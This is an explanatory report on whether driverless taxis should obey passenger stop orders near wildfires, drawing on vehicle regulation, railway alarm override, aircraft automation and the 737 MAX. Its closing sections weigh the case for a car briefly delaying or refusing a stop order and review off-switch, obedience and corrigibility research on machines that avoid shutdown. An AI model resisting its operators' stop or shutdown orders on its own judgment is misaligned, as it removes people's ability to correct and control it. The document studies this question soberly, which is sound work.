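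One good reason for this is that a child in the front seat should not be able to brake hard on a motorway by stepping on a pedal. But it means passengers cannot assume that pressing a brake pedal will order the car to stop. The manufacturer has to provide some other way to stop the car, and passengers have to know about it before they need it.

#### Police and firefighters

Under draft UN guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it, an automated driving system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road-safety agents", such as police officers. These instructions may come through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. If the system cannot detect or respond to them itself, the manufacturer may rely on a remote worker or let the agent drive the car.

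The examples include orders to stop (such as pulling over), to move (such as getting out of the way), to avoid a particular road, and not to overtake. The Waymo behind the rolling roadblock missed the instruction not to overtake. The examples do not include turning round and driving back along a closed road. A manufacturer could still comply on Interstate 280 by letting an officer drive, as Waymo did, but this would not be possible in a car with no controls and no replacement for them.

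Under another proposal in the guidance, somebody must normally verify the condition of a driverless car's ADS after a collision before the car resumes driving. GlobalAutoRegs describes an exception that lets the agent drive the car manually if it has to move before that check is possible. The drafters have thus accepted that waiting for a check can be worse than moving, and they could apply the same reasoning to a car in the path of a fire.

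Even the finished guidance will explain the rules without adding to them. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

#### Doors, and the time after the stop

The June package also included amendments to the UN regulation on door latches and hinges, which the Council of the EU listed among the items for the vote. One proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would add requirements for door-locking devices on vehicles with fully driverless features, and for warnings when doors are not properly closed. The warnings could prevent some cases in which an open door keeps an empty robotaxi from moving.

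The law is largely unsettled on what a car must do after it has stopped. A British paper of September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists as an open question what obligations a car has after it reaches a mitigated risk condition. Another British paper suggests possible new requirements for an automated driving system that expects remote support and does not receive it. San Francisco's blackout showed why such a rule would be useful. The second paper also defines "remote termination", an order that disables an automated driving feature until somebody lifts it. Regulators would need to be careful with that power during an evacuation, because it could immobilise cars on the only road out.

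Some differences between cars with and without a human fallback are also unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in April 2026 experts recommended removing an explanation of how each kind would reach its stopped state, because the drafting group had not fully explored the question.

### US federal law

No US federal safety standard requires a driverless car to have a stop button, or to find a safe place when it leaves its ODD. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A failure in floods can lead to a recall, as it did for Waymo, even though no standard mentions floods.

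The main obstacle to cars without manual controls is that many standards were written for cars with drivers. Some require a particular control or use one in the official test, as NHTSA noted when it asked for ideas on how to amend them. The car brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. In 2022 the agency rewrote its crash protection standards so that they no longer depend on a car having a steering wheel and a driver's seat. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a wider research project on how 81 standards apply to new designs. Removing the requirement for a pedal makes a car without one legal, but it does not give passengers a substitute.

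A manufacturer can also apply for an exemption. The usual kind covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. Early in 2026, members of the House of Representatives proposed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would raise the limit to 90,000. NHTSA may attach conditions to an exemption, as it did in 2020 when it required the delivery company Nuro to report on its driverless vans. It could likewise require a robotaxi company to provide a stop button and a plan for wildfires. Under the higher limit, such conditions could apply to many more vehicles.

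The UN vote does not change US law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so gives written notice with the reason.

On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also opened a docket for public comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. The possible chapters include interactions with emergency responders, remote assistance, accessible design and behaviour after a crash. None of the listed titles concerns natural disasters or passengers' orders, though several chapters could cover them. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and companies will not be required to follow the guidance.

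### California's emergency rules

When California first regulated driverless cars in 2012, it assumed that somebody would be ready to drive. The law required an automated car to let its operator take control through the brake, accelerator or steering wheel. Later rules allowed cars with nobody at the controls, and the state then had to decide how police and firefighters would deal with them.

Most of the requirements are in California's Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024 and took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies must keep a telephone line for emergency responders, and each car must have a voice link that lets a nearby responder speak to a remote worker. Under accompanying rules from the state's vehicle regulator, the company must respond within 30 seconds. One caller waited 53 minutes during the San Francisco blackout, so a company that met this limit would be much more useful in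 a fire.

Responders can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies an area on a map. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The message is a legal order to move, so the taxi in the canyon could not satisfy it by parking on the shoulder inside the area.

The company has two minutes to direct its cars, but the cars may take much longer to get out, and a legal requirement to leave does not help an ADS that cannot turn round on a closed road. A map of the closed area also does not show which way out is clear, so a fleet that left by the nearest edge could drive into the fire.

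Somebody also has to send the message. The evacuation order in the Palisades fire came late, and a message that depended on the same officials could be just as late. Passengers cannot send the message themselves. If they see the fire first, they can call 911 or the company, but neither call requires the car to move.

Responders may need to move a stuck car. California has long required companies testing driverless cars to give police a plan that explains how to switch off the automated mode and remove the car from the road. The plan need not involve driving the car, so for one with no steering wheel it might rely on a tow truck. In a wildfire, towing would work only if the truck reached the car in time.

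Assembly Bill 1777 also lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to fine. The Act contains no express exception for escaping from danger. An officer would be unlikely to issue a notice to a car that crossed a solid line to escape flames, but engineers cannot count on that when they write the software. A company that wanted to be certain of obeying traffic law could still program the car to stay in its lane.

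## How do trains and aircraft treat a dangerous human command?

Railways let a trained driver postpone a passenger's order to stop until the train reaches a safer place. Some aircraft go further, limiting what the pilot can do or taking over for a few seconds to avoid hitting the ground. These powers apply in a few situations where the designers could usually work out beforehand which action would be safer. They have saved lives, but a faulty sensor has also led one airliner's software to keep counteracting its pilots' commands until the aircraft crashed.

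### Why a burning train should leave the tunnel

Passengers can walk clear of a burning train in the open air, where the smoke rises away, but in a tunnel the smoke is trapped and they may have to walk a long way through it. For new tunnels over a kilometre long, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014) requires an exit to the surface at least every 1,000 metres or a passage to a neighbouring tunnel at least every 500 metres. The walkway beside the track may be only 80 centimetres wide.

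In 1969 a sleeper train caught fire in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. The rules required crews to stop at once, but this crew drove out of the tunnel before stopping, and nobody died. The railway punished them for breaking the rule. In 1972 a dining car caught fire in the same tunnel, the crew stopped as the rule required, and 30 people died. The railway then set fire to moving test carriages, changed the rule and withdrew the earlier punishment.

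Under the European regulation, a burning train leaves the tunnel "whenever possible". Otherwise it may stop at an evacuation and rescue point, a marked place with water for firefighters and a way for passengers to reach a safe area.

The train must also last long enough to reach a rescue point. The European Union's rolling-stock rules (2025) sort passenger trains into two categories. Category A trains may use lines where rescue points are no more than 5 kilometres apart. Their brakes must keep working for four minutes in a fire, in which time a train at 80 km/h would cover 5.3 kilometres. Category B trains may use tunnels of any length. They must keep braking and traction for 15 minutes at 80 km/h or more, which is enough to cover 20 kilometres, the greatest distance the tunnel rules allow between rescue points for these trains.

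Engineers have therefore matched the train's endurance to the distance it may have to cover. Category B trains must also keep a fire from spreading for 15 minutes, so passengers can move to another part of the train while it keeps going. None of the rules for driverless cars matches a car's endurance in smoke or heat to the distance it may have to drive, and passengers in a taxi can't move away from a fire while it keeps going because it has only one cabin.

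### What happens when a passenger pulls the alarm

On many older trains, the alarm handle worked the brakes directly. On a modern European train, pulling it orders a stop that the driver can often postpone, which railway engineers call emergency-brake override. Under EU rules, the result depends on where the train is and whether the driver responds.

| Situation | What the brakes do | What the driver may do |
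|---|---|---|
| At a platform or leaving one | Stop the train at once | Release the brakes only after the train has stopped |
| Elsewhere, and the driver acknowledges the alarm in time | Nothing automatically | Keep going or stop |
| Elsewhere, and the driver does not respond | Begin braking after about 10 seconds | Override the braking at any time |

The 10-second limit has a tolerance of one second either way. In 10 seconds, a train at 80 km/h covers about 220 metres, and one at 300 km/h covers more than 800. The limit applies only to the driver's response. Once the driver has acknowledged the alarm, the train can continue for several kilometres.

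The stricter rule at platforms probably exists because a departing train can drag someone caught in a door. Stopping is almost certainly right in that case, and station staff are close by. Under the EU rules, a train is departing from the moment its doors lock until it has partly left the platform.

EN 16334-1, the mainline part of the European passenger-alarm standard, takes the same approach. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, the alarm should let the driver keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location, but should stop the train automatically if it is at a platform or the driver does not acknowledge the alarm. APTA's *Passenger Brake Alarm and Crew Emergency Brake Device* (2024) is the US counterpart for new passenger trains.

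Several safeguards prevent the driver's power from becoming a way to ignore passengers. Once a passenger sets off an alarm, no passenger can cancel it. The driver's acknowledgement must be noticeable where somebody pulled the handle. On trains with no other staff, the driver must also be able to speak to the people there.

A separate device checks that the driver is alert. If the driver does not touch a control for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds, the train gives a warning and then brakes. If the alarm system is not working, pulling the handle applies the brakes directly. Braking can therefore be delayed only while a working alarm connects the passengers to a driver who is awake.

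### Metros without a driver

Driverless metros follow the same principle, but the human decides from a control centre. IEC's *Railway applications* (2005), an early specification from the international electrical standards body, graded trains by how automated they are. At the highest grade, with no staff on board, it made the technical system, control-centre staff, or both responsible for handling emergencies.

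EN 16334-2 is the current European standard for passenger alarms on metros and trams. According to the preview in iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, its aims include stopping the train under the operator's rules and letting it "keep moving, subject to conditions", or stop at a safe location. On a driverless train, the alarm goes to the control centre, and each alarm point must have a microphone and a loudspeaker.

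The standard allows the alarm to fail to request the brakes less than once in every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, of continuous running. A driverless train may need a lower failure rate. Nobody can switch off an alarm point remotely, and software cannot do so automatically, so the operator must send somebody to the train before taking a passenger alarm out of use.

IEC (2009) lists "emergency stop demand" and "emergency call device" as separate safeguards on driverless trains, but MOIA's red "SOS/Stop" button only starts a call. Separate controls would make it clearer to a frightened passenger whether they were stopping the vehicle or asking for help.

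Driverless metros also control where a train stops when the danger is outside it. Siemens, which builds such systems, describes sensors that detect a person or large object falling onto the track at a station. An approaching train brakes immediately if it is close. If it is further away, it can continue to the start of the platform and stop there, so passengers do not have to wait in the tunnel.

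A train that fails to stop can also frighten people if nobody explains why. In September 2019, a driverless train in Paris ran through three stations without stopping. The operator said there had been a technical incident but no risk of a collision. The Local's *Paris Metro passengers get 'fright of their life' on runaway driverless train* (2019) reports that some passengers feared for their lives. A driverless car that drove past its passengers' chosen stop to escape a fire could cause the same panic, and someone might try to open a door.

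### Three fires, or apparent fires

The worst of the three accidents happened in Daegu, South Korea, on 18 February 2003. A man set fire to a metro train at Jungangno station, and the flames spread through its carriages. Controllers told the driver of a train coming the other way that there was a fire, but instructed him only to proceed with caution. He stopped beside the burning train. The power then failed, so his train could not leave.

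He told his passengers to stay seated while he asked for instructions. When he finally fled, he took the master key with him, which left many of the doors shut. The fire killed 192 people, most of them on the second train.

The second train needed to stop before the station or run through without stopping while the train still had power. Stopping at a platform is normally the safest thing a metro train can do, and telling passengers to stay seated is normally sound advice. Both became deadly because the fire was a few metres away. Waymo's advice to stay in a stopped car has the same weakness.

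A fire in the Channel Tunnel on 18 November 1996 shows how the opposite rule can fail. Staff saw flames on a train carrying lorries as it entered the tunnel in France. The operator's policy was to drive a burning train out at the other end, about 50 kilometres away, and fight the fire there. But a warning light in the cab indicated a fault that could derail the train, so the driver stopped well inside the tunnel. The power then failed and smoke surrounded the front of the train.

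The 34 people on board had to wait in the smoke until the ventilation cleared enough of it for them to reach the service tunnel. Some needed hospital treatment, but all survived. The operator then dropped its policy of driving burning lorry trains out of the tunnel and told crews to stop beside an exit and evacuate. After another fire in 2008, it built firefighting stations inside the tunnel where a burning lorry train could stop.

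The driver had to weigh a fire against a possible derailment, and he stopped for understandable reasons. The original plan depended on the train staying fit to drive for the whole distance and had no good fallback. A car escaping a wildfire could face the same problem if its tyres or sensors failed halfway.

#### Clapham Common

On 5 May 2023, passengers broke the windows of a train at Clapham Common in London to escape, although the train had stopped as designed and there was no fire. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common London Underground* (2024), a report by the British rail accident investigators (RAIB), describes the events.

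Smoke was coming from under one carriage, probably because dirt and grinding paste had heated up on part of the braking equipment. As the train left the station, a passenger pulled the alarm. On this type of train, the alarm applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform, but lets the train continue to the next station if it is entirely in a tunnel. The train stopped with two carriages in the tunnel and four beside the platform.

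The driver could not open the platform doors without also opening doors in the tunnel. The driver asked the passengers over the intercom what had happened, but could not hear them clearly through the noise. Believing this was a routine case of hot brake dust, the driver concentrated on reaching the controller, who was busy with another incident. For about four and a half minutes, nobody made an announcement to the roughly 500 people on board.

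A station assistant on the platform could have opened the doors with a valve on the outside of the train. The rule book allowed this in an emergency, but the assistant thought this required permission and kept radioing a manager who did not answer. Meanwhile, two passengers set off fire alarms, and a recorded message told everyone to leave the station. People inside and outside the train started breaking windows.

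About 100 passengers had climbed out before the assistant, on the control room's instructions, began opening the doors. A few reported minor injuries. The injuries could have been much worse, because the platform is only 3.7 metres wide, with electrified track on both sides. Another train happened to be standing on the far side, which reduced the risk of a fall onto the track.

RAIB did not treat the passengers as irrational. People in a crowd act on the information they have, and these passengers had smoke, locked doors and no explanation. Under the European tunnel rules, a stop of more than ten minutes is not a threat in itself, but it may lead passengers to evacuate on their own. At Clapham Common, passengers began to evacuate in under three minutes.

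Training was part of the cause. A London Underground leaflet told drivers to explain a stop between stations within 30 seconds, but the emergency procedure required them to tell the controller before telling passengers. The company had added a suspected train fire exercise to its training after a similar evacuation at Holland Park in 2013, but dropped it in 2016. In April 2025 the rail regulator still counted two of the three recommendations from Clapham Common as open, including one on procedures and training for unusual events, according to Stewart (2025), in *RAIB Report*.

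Stopping for the alarm was reasonable, because the same stop could have saved a life if a passenger's arm had been caught in a door. The stop became dangerous because nobody explained it or opened the doors. A driverless car's software can easily announce, within seconds, why the car has stopped or why it has not stopped yet.

### Limits that an airline pilot cannot exceed

In most Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the sidestick sends the pilot's commands to computers that move the control surfaces, a system called fly-by-wire. In normal operation the computers also keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces at which it can fly safely. If the pilot commands more than the envelope allows, the computers take the aircraft to the limit and hold it there.

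On the A320, for example, the computers stop the pilot from banking more than 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times normal gravity), or raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose most of their lift. This makes some emergencies simpler, because a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the best climb available without stalling.

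Envelope protection limits how hard a pilot can manoeuvre, but not where the pilot flies. A pilot can still descend into a mountain while keeping an Airbus within its envelope. Envelope protection is therefore closer to the UN rule that lets a car soften a dangerous jerk of the steering wheel than to a car that keeps driving after a person orders it to stop.

The protection also depends on accurate data. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 over the Indian Ocean sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were stalling and twice pushed the nose down sharply. When the captain first pulled back on the stick, the aircraft did not respond. The dives injured more than 100 people, many of whom hit the ceiling.

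When the flight computers detect that their data are unreliable, they normally drop some of the limits and give the pilots more authority, which can also be dangerous. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection stopped working. The confused crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots train for years and still may not cope with a sudden handover, and a sleepy passenger in a driverless taxi is less likely to.

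In Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, the controls instead become much heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it. This reduces accidental mistakes while leaving the final decision to the pilot. A car could similarly ask passengers to confirm an order to stop near a fire, though confirming would take time.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

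The F-16 fighter has a system that takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to operational F-16s in 2014. It works in four steps:

1. The computer continuously predicts the aircraft's path and the path it would follow in an automatic recovery.
2. It compares the recovery path with a stored map of the terrain.
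3. If the recovery path is about to touch the ground, with only a second or two to spare, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

The system acts late by design, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that interfered with ordinary flying. The designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing a crash. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it can treat the lack of action as evidence that something is wrong. The pilot can still override it with a switch on the stick.

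In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground at supersonic speed. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up before the student could. The Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots in its first seven years.

This is strong evidence that a machine should sometimes act without waiting for a human, but much weaker evidence that it should resist a clear human order. In a typical save, the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else, so few of these pilots wanted the aircraft to do what it was doing. The closest case on the road is the taxi passenger who is asleep when the fire arrives. A passenger who sees the fire and demands a stop is more like a conscious F-16 pilot, who can use the override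 switch.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main example against automation that resists its operator. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when it calculated that the nose was too high.

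The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

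Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the tail's motor, and had landed safely. The pilots on the next day's flight could have done the same, but they had to work out what was wrong while alarms sounded and the controls pulled against them.

On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. By then Boeing had told pilots about the switches, and the crew used them. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

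Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

Each change would also make sense for a car that delays a stop order. The car would need a second, independent sign of danger, such as an official fire warning as well as its own cameras. It would delay the stop only once, so a second press of the button would not restart the delay. Its occupants would also need a way to override the car if it was wrong, which is the hardest condition to meet in a car without a steering wheel.

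MCAS was meant to deal with a rare situation, but a faulty sensor could trigger it on an ordinary flight. Fire-escape software in a car could fail in the same way. If it misidentified barbecue smoke or steam as a wildfire, the car could keep driving down a quiet street despite a sensible order to stop.

### What a car can borrow

The structure of the railway alarm transfers fairly well to driverless taxis. The vehicle responds to a stop order immediately, somebody has a short time to choose a better place, and the vehicle stops if nobody does. But the railway relies on a driver or control centre that can answer within about ten seconds. Waymo usually takes up to a minute to answer, so a taxi under the railway rule would often stop before a worker had looked at the scene.

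The maker could let the automated driving system (ADS) itself acknowledge the order. That would remove the delay, but also the independent check. A train driver who postpones a stop can see the track, speak to the passengers and understand what a fire is. An ADS that had mistaken smoke for pedestrians would have to catch the error itself.

Fixed track makes it much safer for a train to keep going. The driver does not have to choose a route, the signals show whether the line ahead is clear, and nobody is turning round in front of the train. The canyon taxi might meet a fallen tree, a fire engine or a queue of people escaping. Planning to drive four kilometres down the road is therefore less reliable than planning to run four kilometres through a tunnel, even if both vehicles work perfectly.

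Refuges are easier to copy. Railway engineers choose and equip stopping points before a tunnel opens, and tell the driver where to stop. Bare car parks stored in a robotaxi's map would serve the same purpose, but they would lack the water supply and firefighting access of a railway rescue point and might be full during a fire.

Driverless taxis largely lack trained staff. New London Underground drivers get three weeks in a classroom and 9 to 12 weeks of practical training, yet the driver at Clapham Common still misjudged the situation. Taxi passengers get no training, which is a reason to give them simple controls and clear instructions. The car should still take their reports into account, because on the canyon road they may be the first to see the flames.

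A voice link transfers best to driverless cars, provided that the car can give the first message without it. If passengers press the stop button beside burning grass, the car could announce at once that it will stop at the gravel car park 300 metres ahead, about 36 seconds away at 30 km/h. A remote worker could then join the conversation. The announcement would also let passengers correct the car, for example if they could see that the car park was already on fire.

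Trains, like Waymos, normally can't move off until their doors are closed, but EU rules give the train driver a manual override for exceptional situations. A driverless car could have a similar exception, so that an empty taxi with an open door could move slowly out of the only lane leading away from a fire. It would first need to confirm that nobody was getting in or out.

The largest difference is how certain the threat is. The F-16's computer uses a map to calculate almost exactly when the aircraft will hit the ground. A train driver with a fire on board knows that the train is in a tunnel and that the tunnel ends. The canyon taxi can only estimate whether the wildfire will reach it.

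A car stopped on a railway crossing comes closest to the F-16's situation, because its map shows exactly where the danger is. If a frightened passenger ordered the car to stop on the rails, it could drive off them and stop on the far side within seconds, as long as there was room.

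## Should a car ever refuse an order to stop?

A car should almost never refuse an order to stop outright, but a short delay is often justified. Driving on is easiest to justify when stopping immediately would probably kill somebody, such as on a railway crossing, but even then the car can usually stop a few seconds later.

The stay-or-move formula does not settle whether a car may refuse an order to stop, because it does not account for the order. Such an order is evidence that a passenger has noticed something the car has missed. Ignoring it also denies passengers a decision about their own lives, a harm that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

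### Refusing, delaying and asking

Suppose the canyon taxi is driving away from the fire at 30 km/h when a passenger presses a stop button. The software could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the car does | Distance before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | Brakes firmly | About 9 m |
| Ask | Warns of the fire, waits five seconds for an answer, then brakes | About 50 m |
| Delay | Drives to the gravel car park and stops there | 300 m |
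| Refuse | Drives on to the town | 4 km |

A car that delays still stops, 36 seconds later. But a car that keeps rejecting stopping places as unsafe has in effect refused the order, so any delay needs a limit that the software cannot extend.

Some research software penalises delay and refusal alike. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated car that learns by gaining and losing points. After a stop command, it loses 50 points whenever it holds its speed or accelerates, compared with 10 for ordinary unsafe behaviour. It loses nothing while braking and gains two points at a standstill. Such a car would learn to start braking immediately, even on a railway crossing, unless other penalties outweighed the 50 points.

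A car can also turn down a request and offer something safer. In *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving software, cars refuse to open their doors while moving, tell the passenger why, and suggest stopping first. Refusing this way is sensible only if the car then obeys the order to stop.

### The case for always obeying

Adults may take risks with their own lives. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed panel of 14 lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, held that personal autonomy includes making objectively unreasonable decisions. It found no ethical rule that always puts safety before freedom. Wanting to stop near a wildfire can also be reasonable, as when a passenger would rather shelter in a bare field than drive past flames.

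Passengers may also know about dangers the car has not detected. They can smell burning plastic under a seat, hear someone shouting, or get a call from a neighbour about a new fire further down the road. They often cannot explain this to the software in time, but a stop button lets them act without explaining.

The most serious objection to letting a car refuse an order to stop is that its software may be wrong, as the flight software was in the 737 MAX crashes. If a false fire report sent the car down the wrong road, the car would also rely on that report to ignore its passengers, and they would lose the stop button when they most needed it. A hacker who could forge a fire warning could abduct people, because the car would not let them stop it.

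A stop button that always works is valuable even if nobody presses it. Passengers can board without trusting all of the car's software, and they have less reason to reach for a door handle when something seems wrong. Engineers can also test this simple rule much more thoroughly than one with exceptions for fires, floods and attackers.

*AVD* (2026) describes a powered wheelchair whose emergency stop button outranks every other input and stays on until somebody physically releases it. The automatic safety monitor comes next, and can stop the chair but never start or steer it. The occupant's joystick overrules a remote operator. This arrangement works well for a wheelchair, which moves slowly and can stop almost anywhere, but it would work poorly for a car on a railway crossing because it assumes that a stopped vehicle is safe.

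### The case for refusing sometimes

Some passengers cannot judge when to press a stop button. A toddler may press it because it is red, and an eight-year-old may press it on a highway to avoid going to school. A drunk or panicking adult may insist on getting out beside burning grass.

A passenger's age and sobriety are poor guides to whether an order to stop is right. A 14-year-old who tells a car to stop before it enters floodwater is right, and a drunk passenger may be the only person who can smell smoke in the cabin.

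Orders can also come from people who mean harm. A violent passenger might stop the car in a deserted place, or a criminal dressed as a police officer might wave it to the roadside. A human driver who suspected an imposter might keep moving slowly while phoning the police to check. But a passenger might also press the stop button to escape an attacker inside the car, and the software cannot identify who pressed it.

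The argument from liberty is weakest when the stop endangers someone who has not chosen it. One passenger may order a stop while another begs to go on and a child is asleep in the car. The stopped car may also trap the people behind it.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal largely on whom a refusal protects. Users could overrule a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects other people. They could also overrule a refusal based on the law. In one example, a robotaxi declines to make an illegal U-turn, and a passenger who needs to get to a hospital forces it to. The machine would always have to give its reasons for refusing.

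The proposal is not entirely consistent. Slavkovik and colleagues also discuss a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its blind owner in front of a car running a red light, and they would not let the owner overrule the dog, although the owner is the one in danger. Perhaps the difference is that the owner cannot see the car. That suggests passengers, too, could reasonably be allowed to accept a risk to themselves once they know about it. A car that detects a fire should therefore tell its passengers before it gives their order less weight.

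Guide dogs are the usual model for machines that disobey. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes a dog that refuses to cross an unsafe road from one that briefly takes control by pulling its owner away from an obstacle. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this as a mathematical game between a human leader and a helper who knows more about the hazards. In this game, the helper can prevent harm by refusing dangerous orders, and can still reach the goal if a safe path exists. The paper acknowledges that real hazards move and AI systems make mistakes.

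These examples are a much stronger argument for letting a car refuse to move than for letting it refuse to stop. A guide dog that wrongly refuses to cross leaves its owner on the pavement, free to reconsider or ask for help. Passengers in a car that wrongly refuses to stop cannot get out, and the car carries them at speed further from where they wanted to be.

### The off-switch game

The best-known mathematical argument about machines and stop orders comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. They imagined a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human, but which is unsure what would benefit the human. The game has three steps:

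1. The robot considers an action. Its value to the human, *U*, is unknown to the robot, and switching off counts as zero.
2. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait.
3. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

In the taxi example, the action is driving on, and switching off means stopping. Suppose the software estimates a 70% chance that driving on is worth +10 to the passengers and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Driving on regardless of any order to stop has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, while stopping has a value of zero.

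Now suppose the car lets the passengers decide, and they always let it continue in the good cases and stop it in the bad ones. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 = 7, so deferring gains 3 points. The car has no reason to disable its off switch, because the passengers use it only when stopping is better.

People make mistakes, though. The table shows the gain from deferring if the passengers choose wrongly some of the time, whichever choice is right.

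| Passengers' error rate | Car 70% sure that driving on is better | Car 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +3 | +0.5 |
| 5% | +2.5 | 0 |
| 10% | +2 | −0.5 |
| 30% | 0 | −2.5 |
| 40% | −1 | −3.5 |

With these equal stakes, the car should defer whenever the passengers are less likely to be wrong than it is. A car that is 95% sure should therefore ignore passengers who are wrong 10% of the time, provided it really is right 95% of the time.

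Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a smoother model, in which people make fewer mistakes as more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then:

**Gain from deferring** = *σ*² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to *U*) − |*μ*| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

A robot gains more from deferring to a human when it is less certain what is good for them, and less when the human's choices have little to do with what is good for them. A completely certain robot would defer only to someone who never made a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics.

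A company cannot solve the problem by making its software as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less helpful.

The paper's car example is a toddler travelling alone to preschool. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch", but that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. They do not discuss fires, floods or dangerous places to stop. Their model of human error also fits a wildfire poorly, because a frightened person may make more mistakes as the danger grows.

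### When the software has the wrong goals

The game assumes that the robot correctly represents its own uncertainty. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when it does not. The robot in that paper learns what a person values from that person's orders, then chooses the action that seems best for them.

If a robot has a correct model and the person giving it orders sometimes errs, the best such robot does better on average than one that follows every order. To do so, it must sometimes disobey, and over time it comes to follow only the orders that are right. On its own, this is a strong argument for letting a car refuse an order to stop.

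The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In the simulations, each action had ten features that could matter. Robots whose models lacked some of these features obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

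Driverless cars probably have the missing-feature problem, because ordinary planning software does not count smoke in the cabin when it scores possible actions. If a passenger orders a stop because the air is becoming hard to breathe, the software rates the order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how often it would have chosen the same action itself after hearing one order. If the share is not close to 100%, it keeps obeying. No passenger will give a car ten orders during wildfires, but a company could apply the test to ordinary stop orders across its fleet. If the software would have rejected many of those orders, the company should not let it refuse orders to stop.

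The paper mentions cars twice, both times in examples of a person taking over the driving rather than ordering the car to stop. A car should defer to an owner who takes over because the car is driving too fast in snow, but it should not let a child accidentally switch on manual driving.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors in a robot's goals can remove its reason to follow shutdown instructions. Carey argues for systems that would still shut down even if only one small, verified module worked correctly. In a car, that module might be a separate circuit that stops the car within a fixed time of the order, whatever the planning software has calculated. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly proves that maximising expected reward alone does not guarantee that a machine will accept shutdown.

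Even a correct model may not be enough if the car and its passengers know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a machine helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid shutdown when it has information the human lacks. For example, the taxi may have received a fire warning that its passengers have not seen, so their order to stop is sensible given what they know, but wrong.

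The natural remedy is to tell the passengers about the warning. Garber and colleagues found that more communication never lowers the expected result, but that limited communication can make the best strategy less deferential to humans. A brief message such as "fire nearby" may therefore not be enough to make the car's software and the passengers agree.

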